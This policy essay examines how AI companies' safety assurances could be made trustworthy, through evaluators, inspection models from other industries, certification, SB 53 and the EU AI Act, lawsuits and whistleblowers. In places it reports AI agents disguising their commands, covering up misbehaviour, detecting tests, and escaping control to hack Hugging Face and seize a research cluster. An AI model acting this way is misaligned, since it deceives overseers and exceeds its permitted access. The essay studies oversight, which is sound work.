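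Publishing the evidence works similarly because it lets anyone act as the second evaluator. Cotra argues that open evidence and methods make it much easier to tell which evaluators are competent, and harder for companies to get away with hiring overly friendly ones. Outside scientists would also have different incentives, since a catastrophe could harm them but they wouldn't share in the profits from faster progress. They would not each have to be trustworthy, as long as some were eager to find mistakes.

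The assessment of Anthropic reduced how much the public has to take on trust, but shifted some of the remaining trust to METR. Brinsa sets the wording of the public August report beside the passages from the private version that have since come out, so readers can check whether the public report understated the speed-up. They need to trust only that the quotations are accurate, and Anthropic would have had good reason to correct any that were not. To accept METR's overall conclusions, though, readers have to trust METR about evidence they cannot see. That trust may well be justified, because METR has much less to gain from a false answer than Anthropic does. But readers who doubt METR's judgement are no better able to check it than to check Anthropic's.

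Evaluators depend on the company's records. After reviewing an Anthropic risk report in 2025, METR said that its own review practices at the time would not be reliable if a developer tried to game them. Records can also be false when the developer is honest, as happened when OpenAI's agents disguised the commands they had run. In October METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that companies should protect the tools that record what their agents do as carefully as their most critical security systems.

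## What has kept inspectors honest in other industries?

Many inspectors in other industries have depended on the companies they inspect for money or access, as AI evaluators now do. Some misled the public for years, while others seem to have been strict. The best evidence on why they differ comes from a study of pollution in India, in which researchers changed the inspectors' incentives at some plants but not at others.

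### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates. But Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would typically cost about 40,000 to do properly, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

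The researchers ran a two-year experiment with the state regulator, covering all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They moved 233 plants, chosen at random, to a new system and left 240 under the old one. Under the new system, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also based pay on accuracy, giving the more accurate half of auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

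Towards the end, the colleges also remeasured pollution at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The legal limit for particles from boiler chimneys was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded it, but the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'. An auditor who wanted to please a plant's owner without attracting attention would pick a number in that range.

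Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the change seems to be due to better incentives rather than better auditors.

Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants in the old system. That figure depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the old system, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Honest reports changed what plants did mainly where a bad report risked a severe penalty. The regulator usually threatened closure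 or cut off utilities when a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but seldom did so for small violations.

Duflo and colleagues tested the reforms as a package, so they could not say how much each part contributed. They thought the parts needed one another. Without rechecks, for example, an auditor could have pocketed the higher fee and still taken a bribe. Rechecking a fifth of the readings can be a strong deterrent. If the rechecks are independent and an auditor falsifies ten readings, there is about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) that at least one will be rechecked. Over a longer period, though, the colleges might have started to collude with the auditors.

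### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled mortgages into securities, then chose and paid an agency to rate them. Many investors would buy only highly rated securities, so a strict agency risked losing the next deal to a rival. When house prices fell, many securities with top ratings turned out to be very risky.

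Two studies suggest that business interests, and not only a lack of skill, distorted credit ratings. Griffin and Tang, cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared two teams at one agency that judged securities built from bundles of debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team that dealt with business, and the gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by those companies had more business at stake.

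A few credit rating agencies dominated the market, and each had a valuable reputation to protect. That was not enough to ensure careful ratings, partly because few borrowers defaulted while house prices were rising, so a careless rating looked as good as a careful one. An AI evaluator that gave a lenient assessment could also keep its reputation for years if nothing went wrong.

In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the credit rating agencies under which customers had to pay for ratings up front. This made it harder for a bank to pay only for a rating it liked. But the bank still chose the agency, so it could take its next deal to another one.

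### Boeing's 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets employees of aircraft makers do some of its certification work, since the makers have more engineers who know the aircraft. These employees represent the FAA, but the company pays their salaries. In January 2011 the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling praised this as a good example of industry and government sharing experts. Major aviation accidents had fallen from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five in 1991, even though airlines were operating at least ten times as many flights.

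Two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* reports that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to this problem in a simulator, and had called it "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing did not tell the FAA about the test, and had no legal duty to. Business Jet Traveler reports that one of the FAA's representatives at Boeing raised concerns inside the company in 2016 but did not pass them on to the FAA.

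The fullest account is the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote it, but a survey of FAA employees supports its criticism of the agency. Among employees who worked on aircraft certification, 54% said the FAA did not delegate this work appropriately, and 56% thought outside influence was affecting safety. FAA managers also overruled their technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020).

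Boeing had little to fear from the FAA's penalties. In 2015 it agreed to pay $12 million to settle a group of earlier cases. Most of them came from a period in which Boeing made more than $80 billion in gross profit, so the settlement was less than 0.015% of that profit.

Both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the 737 MAX's certification followed the rules. If so, following the rules was poor evidence that the plane was safe. Good Morning America reported that the FAA's head, Stephen Dickson, told Congress the system was not broken but could improve.

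The day before the first crash, the same aircraft had the same problem on another flight. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, told the crew which switches to use, and they landed safely. The captain reported several warnings but did not mention the switches, so the next crew did not have information that might have saved them.

### The nuclear industry's inspectors

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, American utilities had created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. They paid for it, and its board consisted mostly of their own chief executives. Every utility had a reason to want strict inspections despite this apparent conflict of interest, another of its kind, because a serious accident at one plant could turn the public against them all. The main study of INPO,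 by Rees, is titled *Hostages of Each Other*, which describes their position well.

The commission described in detail how INPO worked in 2011. INPO sent a team of about 20 to inspect each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. Some inspectors were on loan from utilities, but they could not inspect their own. Once a year, INPO's president told the utilities' 26 chief executives every site's grade, from 1 (the best) to 5, at a private meeting. The head of a company with a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot, and a 5 triggered a shutdown.

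Plants with worse grades also paid more for insurance from the utilities' shared insurer, which would probably have stopped covering any company that left INPO. Devanney, a blogger who strongly favours INPO over the government regulator, argues that US law had in effect made the plants one another's insurers.

The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could act when peer pressure failed. Starting in 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees were sleeping on the job. The owner's response did not satisfy the inspectors, and the NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut down. A panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's plan for restarting the plant, and several top executives lost their jobs.

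Over the next three decades, plants had far fewer emergency shutdowns. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but government regulation and operators' experience also changed over that period, and nobody ran an experiment like the one in Gujarat. The Union of Concerned Scientists has said that some inspections were not rigorous enough and has asked whether industry funding compromises INPO. The public cannot settle this by looking at the grades, because INPO keeps them private.

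Industries have done worse when they policed themselves without a regulator behind them. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Four years later, after the banks had badly underestimated the danger of falling house prices, the Commission's chairman ended the programme and called it "fundamentally flawed".

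INPO may be losing some of its influence over the industry. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that only one of nine companies in a government programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. Many of the newcomers have never built a reactor and do not yet have a working plant that could be closed because of another company's accident. Meanwhile, the NRC's chair has cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify fewer government inspections.

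### What AI evaluation could copy

The table compares the main arrangements on five points.

| Inspectors | Who chose them | Who paid them | Who rechecked | After a bad finding | How failures came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | Almost nobody | The regulator seldom used the audits | Researchers remeasured pollution |
| Gujarat, new system | Researchers, at random | A central fund | Engineering colleges | Heavy penalties for the worst polluters | Routine rechecks |
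| Credit-rating agencies | The bank | The bank | Few people with the same information | The bank could try a rival agency | House prices fell |
| FAA representatives at Boeing | Boeing | Boeing | The FAA, without some key facts | Boeing could keep the design | Two crashes |
| INPO | INPO | All the utilities | The NRC and insurers | Peer pressure, dearer insurance or a shutdown | Inspections and emergency shutdowns |

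Industry money did less harm when the company under inspection could not choose which inspector received it. Each utility paid INPO according to how many reactors it owned, an arrangement much like Gujarat's central fund. At present, an AI company decides which evaluators to let in. AI companies could instead pay into a fund according to their revenue or computing power, and a public body could assign evaluators to companies and pay the evaluators from that fund.

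Random assignment would be harder to copy, because few organisations can evaluate a frontier AI company and each would need months to learn how that company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases. A fixed term of two or three years would give evaluators time to learn the company's systems, and they would not have to please the company to keep their position. The fund would also need to pay well. INPO matched the industry's salaries, and in 2010 it had a budget of $99 million and about 400 employees.

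Rechecks would be easier to introduce. A second evaluator could repeat a random fifth of the first one's tests, or arrive unannounced to check that the company's safeguards were running. Unannounced visits would have had a good chance of catching Anthropic's missing bioweapon filters long before eleven months had passed.

Bad findings also need consequences. Evaluators can embarrass an AI company, but they can't raise its insurance premiums or stop a release. Insurers and large customers could demand good results before doing business with a company. Legal duties would be stronger, because a company could not avoid them by finding a less demanding insurer or customer.

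### Where the comparison fails

Gujarat's rechecks worked because both inspectors measured the same chimney against the same limit. AI evaluators have no agreed limit for deception, or for how likely a model is to escape human control, so two honest teams could study the same model and disagree. Paying evaluators to agree could then teach them to give the conventional answer. It would be safer to reward accuracy on facts that someone can check, such as whether a monitor was switched on, and to publish disagreements about the rest.

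In the oil industry, the American Petroleum Institute wrote many of the standards while also lobbying for the companies. One industry representative told the commission that the institute's standards had become the "lowest common denominator", meaning what almost every company could already meet. The government adopted many of them as regulations. AI companies now write their own safety frameworks, so a government that copied those frameworks into law could repeat the mistake.

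Nuclear inspectors can also learn from a long record of ordinary failures. Emergency shutdowns and workers' radiation doses are common enough to count, and a plant where they are rising probably needs attention. AI companies could keep similar records of incidents in which agents cheat or evade monitoring. But it isn't yet clear how well such incidents predict a catastrophe, and each new model may behave differently from the last, so an insurer would struggle to price the risk.

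Plant operators in Gujarat knew in advance when their auditors were coming and could have run their filters only on that day. The surprise rechecks would have exposed this. Surprise is less useful with AI models, because they can often detect a test even when it is unannounced.

Finally, AI companies are less dependent on one another than nuclear utilities were. Most American utilities in 1979 served their own regions and did not compete for customers, so they could share what they learned. An AI company that has a minor accident may lose customers to its rivals. A catastrophe would hurt every AI company, but that may not be enough to make them open their systems to one another beforehand. The commission thought that trade secrets and fear of antitrust lawsuits might stop oil companies from copying INPO, and AI companies have the same worries. INPO also covered every American utility with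 a nuclear plant, but a club of leading AI companies could not include everyone who adapts a downloadable model.

### Certifying AI systems

In July 2026 Papakonstantinou and colleagues proposed that independent bodies certify AI systems. They argue that AI is what the economist George Akerlof called a "market for lemons", in which buyers can't tell good products from bad ones and so won't pay more for the good ones. A company that spends heavily on safety therefore gets little in return. In a survey of 56 people who work in venture capital, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

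The researchers compared ten existing schemes, including the European Union's AI Act and several voluntary standards. Most were good at checking whether a company had sensible procedures. None required evidence that a system benefited the people it was meant to serve, and only one, a Swiss label, gave buyers a strong signal. The proposed certificate would have several levels, like green building certificates. Certifiers would look at a system in use, and a company would need stronger evidence of good results to reach a higher level.

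One objection is that nobody can measure enough of this yet. Papakonstantinou and colleagues answer that AI companies already produce test results, monitoring logs and incident records, which certifiers could standardise and verify. That answer is good for a system whose results people can count, such as one that helps doctors read X-rays, but weaker for frontier models, because verifying a company's test results would not show whether the model had recognised that it was being tested.

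Another objection is that safety should be a matter of law, which has democratic authority and can compel companies to act. The researchers reply that certification can start while lawmakers catch up. They point to SOC 2, a voluntary standard for protecting customers' data that became almost compulsory once large businesses refused to buy from suppliers without it. However, companies usually choose and pay their own SOC 2 auditors, the same arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

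Papakonstantinou and colleagues recognise that the industry could capture its certifiers. They want certifiers to have no conflicts of interest, methods to be public, and regular checks that different certifiers reach consistent results. Checking for consistency would help, but certifiers can be consistently lenient, as Gujarat's auditors were. A scheme would also need someone to remeasure the results independently, and a way of paying certifiers that keeps companies from shopping for a lenient one.

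A single grade could also hide a serious danger. A building can earn a green certificate by making up for a weakness in one area with strengths in others, but a medical AI system's benefits to patients should not make up for a failure to keep it under control. The proposal therefore includes a minimum standard for risk that every certified system must meet. For frontier models, setting that minimum would be the hardest part, since certifiers would have to decide how much risk of a catastrophe is acceptable and how to measure it.

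## Can law and whistleblowers make false assurances costly?

Certifiers and evaluators depend heavily on what a company tells them, and at present a company risks little by giving them false information. A company eager to release a model would call it safe whether or not it was, so its assurance alone gives the public little reason to believe it. If courts can fine companies for false assurances, calling a model safe exposes a company to a fine only when the assurance is false.

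### How large a penalty?

Suppose a false assurance would let a company release a model early and earn an extra $100 million. A company that cares only about money will compare this gain with the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If that chance is one in five, only a fine above $500 million will deter the company. A fine of $1 million would cost it $200,000 on average, so it would lie unless it feared something else, such as a scandal.

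If companies are fined only for lying, an assurance shows at most that the company believes it, but fining them for being wrong could also reveal how confident they are. Suppose an assurance is worth $50 million to a company, but the company must pay $1 billion if the model turns out to be unsafe, whatever it believed. It will call the model safe only if it thinks the chance of paying is below 5%. This rule would deter careless companies as well as dishonest ones. But it would sometimes punish a careful company that was unlucky, and it would not deter a company that had deceived itself. And because no company can pay more than it owns, a larger fine adds no deterrence once the harm is large enough to bankrupt the company.

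### California's SB 53

In September 2025 California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, which turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty. But each company writes its own framework and can weaken it later if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore drop its promise to pause, as it did in February 2026, without breaking this rule. The duty also gives companies a reason to promise less.

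SB 53 also bars developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks.

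The ban makes an exception for statements "made in good faith" that were also reasonable in the circumstances. Good faith concerns sincerity, while reasonableness is closer to competence. A developer who lies fails the first condition, and the cigarette executive who sincerely believed in the product after ignoring the best evidence would fail the second. The exception protects a developer who investigated carefully and was still wrong. This seems fair, since otherwise careful, honest developers would have reason to say nothing about risks that nobody can measure well.

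It is hard to say what counts as reasonable when experts have no settled way to test for the danger. A court might compare a company with its competitors, but if the whole industry were careless, that standard would be low.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* worried that companies would avoid the risk of making a false statement by not discussing catastrophe at all. The law limits this tactic by requiring large developers to summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new frontier model, but they can still stay silent in interviews. The ban on false or misleading statements could also discourage honest warnings as well as false assurances, because a warning that exaggerates the danger is misleading too.

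The highest penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, late amendments cut this maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception. The exception is easier to defend than the cut, since for a company that earns billions, $1 million is a deterrent only because of the publicity that comes with it.

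### The incident the law missed

Under SB 53, developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The reports are exempt from public records requests. From January 2027 the office will publish a yearly summary without naming companies, so the public will learn how often incidents are reported but won't be able to tell which companies' assurances they cast doubt on.

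The attack on Hugging Face fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to a Politico report cited by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Most of the law's categories of critical incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and nobody was hurt. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Legislators had narrowed some of these categories late in the process to incidents that caused actual harm. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law's author, Scott Wiener, considers the gap a mistake.

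OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August 2026 to extend it to models still in training or testing. It proposed that developers monitor for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. This would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but apparently not what the agents did next, when they took control of a research cluster belonging to OpenAI itself.

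### California sues OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack, using older and broader laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. No court has ruled on these claims.

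Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If both figures count the same kind of event, OpenAI had disclosed no more than a third of them. Many of the others may have been trivial, but the state says it cannot tell because OpenAI refused to give details of every incident it knew about. According to the complaint, as quoted in Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), OpenAI instead handed over public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages.

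California's unfair competition law has no exception for good faith. The state has to show that a statement was likely to deceive the public, but it does not have to prove intent. SB 53 leaves a company's other legal duties in place, so a sincere assurance that is lawful under SB 53 could still violate the older law.

The state is seeking up to $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be only $400,000. But courts can count each misleading message as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court approved about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The state has also asked for court orders to stop the alleged practices, and those orders could affect OpenAI more than the penalties.

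### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers revised it to resemble SB 53 but kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* had noted this difference while both were still bills. The European Union's AI Act has much larger fines.

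| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act, for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
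| Who enforces it | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |

The EU could fine a company with a turnover of $50 billion up to $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times the maximum for a single fine in California. The European Commission can fine a company for breaking the rules, whether negligently or on purpose, and for giving the Commission incorrect or misleading information. It can also demand access to evaluate a model, so it does not have to rely on the company's account.

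The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply with the AI Act. By signing it, developers of the most powerful models agree to write a safety framework, send the Commission a report on each model and, in most cases, use independent evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that does not sign must still obey the act and show in some other way that it does.

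Like SB 53, the AI Act may miss some of the most dangerous work. It excludes research and testing on a model before a company puts it on the market, and the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

### What Anthropic owes its investors

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, so its statements about safety can also cost it money under the Securities Act of 1933. People who bought shares in the offering can sue if the registration statement, the document describing the company to investors, was materially false or misleading. The company is liable even if the mistake was innocent, but its directors and the executives who signed the document can escape liability if they investigated reasonably and had good grounds for believing the document was accurate.

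Damages depend on how far the shares fall. If a company sold $50 billion of shares and they lost a tenth of their value because investors discovered a false statement, the company could owe those investors about $5 billion.

Most assurances about AI safety, however, are opinions. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the US Supreme Court explained how the 1933 act treats opinions. Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, had told investors that it believed its contracts were legal. The federal government later accused the company of taking kickbacks from drug makers, and pension funds that had bought its shares sued.

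Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the court, held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it proves wrong. Omnicare had said it believed its contracts were legal, and that statement was true if Omnicare did believe this. Bernard Williams likewise argues that sincerity requires only that a speaker's words match the speaker's beliefs.

The court also held that a company can mislead investors with a sincere opinion if it hides facts showing that it has no suitable basis for that opinion, because a reasonable investor assumes that it has one. Kagan gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer, or after its lawyers have told it the opposite. By the same reasoning, an AI company could mislead investors by saying it believed its model was safe if it had not tested the model, or if its own safety team had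 concluded that the model was dangerous.

A company does not have to mention every doubt. Kagan wrote that investors would not expect to hear about one junior lawyer's concerns if six senior colleagues had approved the practice. That standard is sensible for ordinary business questions but less comforting when the junior colleague is a safety researcher who has noticed a rare but catastrophic risk.

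Anthropic's August risk report shows how fine these distinctions can be. The report said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of research. Anthropic believed this, but the report left out how close the company's own estimate was to that threshold. An investor who relied on the report might have felt misled. But Anthropic told investors in early November that it might soon reach the threshold, so people who later bought shares in the offering had been warned.

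Outside a public offering, investors who sue over a misleading statement generally have to prove that the company intended to deceive or was reckless. The law also protects forecasts by listed companies if they come with meaningful warnings. This protection does not cover a company's first public offering, but it could cover later promises about models that do not exist yet. It also gives companies a reason to list every conceivable danger, which protects them in court but does little to help readers judge which dangers are likely.

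Securities law protects investors rather than the public. If a false assurance endangers strangers but the share price never falls, investors have no loss to sue over. The law helps everyone else mainly by producing evidence, because a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents it would never have published.

### Employees who speak out

Prosecutors and investors can act on a false assurance only after they learn that it is false, and usually an employee knows first. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, which made up most of many people's wealth.

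Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to former employees' shares. He also said OpenAI had never carried it out. Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI power over those shares. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from them. Until then, the public could learn almost nothing from former employees' silence, because they had the same reason to keep quiet whether they thought OpenAI was safe or reckless.

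One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign, even though he believed that refusing would cost his family about 85% of its wealth. His refusal is strong evidence that he was sincere, but not that he was right about the danger.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, an engineer at Anthropic, resigned in a post on X. ABC News reports that he called for a pause in development to keep "superhuman" systems from escaping their makers' control, and that AI companies used the post to publicise their own safety work. He left just before Anthropic sold shares, and probably could have made more money by staying. But a call for a pause is a judgement about where the technology is going, which outsiders can weigh without knowing any of Anthropic's secrets.

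A single resignation over safety is also weak evidence about a large company. If even a very careful firm with 4,000 employees lost one in a thousand of them over safety each year, it would have about four such resignations annually. A resignation is more informative if the person reveals a fact that others can check, or if many people who know the same work leave at once.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

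In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), the company said "a thorough investigation" had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but did not say what the three had done.

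The researchers gave their own account in a public letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and according to the letter, he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

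Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers might have broken a real rule, and OpenAI might have enforced it more strictly because it disliked what they were doing. Companies need to protect secrets, particularly ones that would help someone steal or misuse a model. But OpenAI has given outsiders no way to compare this case with how it treated other employees who broke the same rule.

The researchers also wrote that they feared the way OpenAI had communicated about their dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is correct, because employees who don't know what is allowed will probably avoid some things that are. OpenAI could reduce the damage by letting an independent person examine the evidence and publish a conclusion.

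### Whom the law protects

SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. Once an employee shows that a protected report probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. This demanding standard puts the burden of proof on the side that has the records. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what they have done about the report.

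But this protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that narrowed who is eligible, and the legislature's analysis confirms that contractors lost protection. An engineer outside the safety team who happens to find a concealed test result would have to rely on California's older whistleblower law, which protects employees who report suspected violations of the law.

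SB 53's protection also depends on whom the employee tells. It covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to act, but not reports to journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. If companies are going to give evaluators nearly the same access as employees, the law should protect employees who answer the evaluators' questions honestly.

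Anthropic's employees gained some federal protection when the company listed its shares. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act bars listed companies from retaliating against people who report suspected fraud on investors. The Securities and Exchange Commission can also pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in a case worth more than $1 million. These rules help someone who can show that the company misled investors about a danger. In the EU, whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. They also protect contractors and, in some circumstances, people who go public.

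Whistleblowers are better at exposing insincerity than incompetence. An employee can reveal that executives saw an alarming result and hid it, but nobody at the company will report a bad test if everyone there believes it is a good one.

### Can openness make experts worse?

Laws that force companies to disclose more could also damage the judgement they are meant to expose. Onora O'Neill argued in her Reith Lectures that deception harms trust more than secrecy, and that people may respond with evasions and half-truths when they know that everything they write will become public. She also warned that professionals who must constantly account for themselves start to aim for whatever is easiest to measure.

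C. Thi Nguyen, the philosopher who described cognitive islands, develops this worry in *Transparency Is Surveillance*. Experts often act on reasons that only other experts can understand. If they must justify every decision to the public, they can invent reasons the public will accept, which is deceptive, or restrict themselves to decisions that outsiders can follow, which wastes their expertise. Nguyen accepts that transparency also exposes corruption and bias, and he thinks people have to choose how much expertise to give up for this protection.

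A safety researcher who has studied many models may think a new one is behaving strangely but be unable to say why. If the model passes every test in the company's published framework, the company may release it because that is easier to defend to investors and journalists than a delay based on the unease of one of its best people. The researcher might also stop writing down doubts that could later appear in a lawsuit.

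Nguyen's argument justifies keeping some internal discussions private, but it is a weak reason to oppose disclosure in general. Companies can report facts, such as whether a monitor was running, how many times agents escaped and whether they followed their own frameworks, without simplifying a subtle judgement. Experts can also explain themselves to other experts, as Anthropic's staff did to METR, without having to persuade the public. The argument is most persuasive where experts have already shown good judgement that outsiders might spoil, but AI developers have not yet shown that they can foresee how their systems will fail.

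O'Neill's position supports SB 53's ban on misleading statements particularly well. If deception is the main threat to trust, the ban addresses it directly, while a requirement to publish more documents may not reduce it.

### Amodei's five principles

In November 2026 Dario Amodei proposed federal legislation that would go well beyond penalties for false statements. Its five elements are risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and limits on the pace of the whole field (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

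*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes the proposed rules. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or started using one internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents. This would close much of the gap in SB 53. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine every frontier model, and the government could block its training, internal use or release if it posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators. Companies might also have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. A final rule would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

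Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single company that defects can endanger everyone. If regulators can stop an unsafe model, the public depends less on the developer's honesty and more on the regulators' competence. Regulators would face the same limits on testing as everyone else.

Anthropic has begun to follow some of the principles voluntarily. It now waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research on improving future models, and it delayed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. These steps probably have some downside for Anthropic, but it can reverse them whenever it likes. A law would be harder to reverse and would also bind its rivals.

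### The case against new rules

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. President Trump has called talk of AI's risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China. The serious argument behind the insult is that American rules would slow American companies while Chinese ones continued, and that the United States could then lose its lead and its influence over how people use AI. In response, Amodei would combine regulation with stricter controls on selling chips to China and better protection against theft, though this would help only if the controls worked.

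Opponents also say the worst dangers are unproven. David Sacks, the White House adviser, attributes calls for a slowdown to a "Doomer Industrial Complex". KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026) reported that investors and founders at a technology festival in San Francisco in October were delighted that the White House wanted companies to police themselves. Start-ups have good reason to fear rules that only large companies can afford to follow, but a threshold like SB 53's $500 million in revenue would exempt most of them from the heaviest duties.

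California sued OpenAI under general consumer law, not a special AI law, which gives opponents of new AI statutes another argument. If courts can already punish misleading assurances, new statutes may add cost without much benefit. But the state sued four months after the attack and says it still lacks basic facts about the other incidents. Consumer law does not require regular reports that would let a regulator notice the problem earlier.

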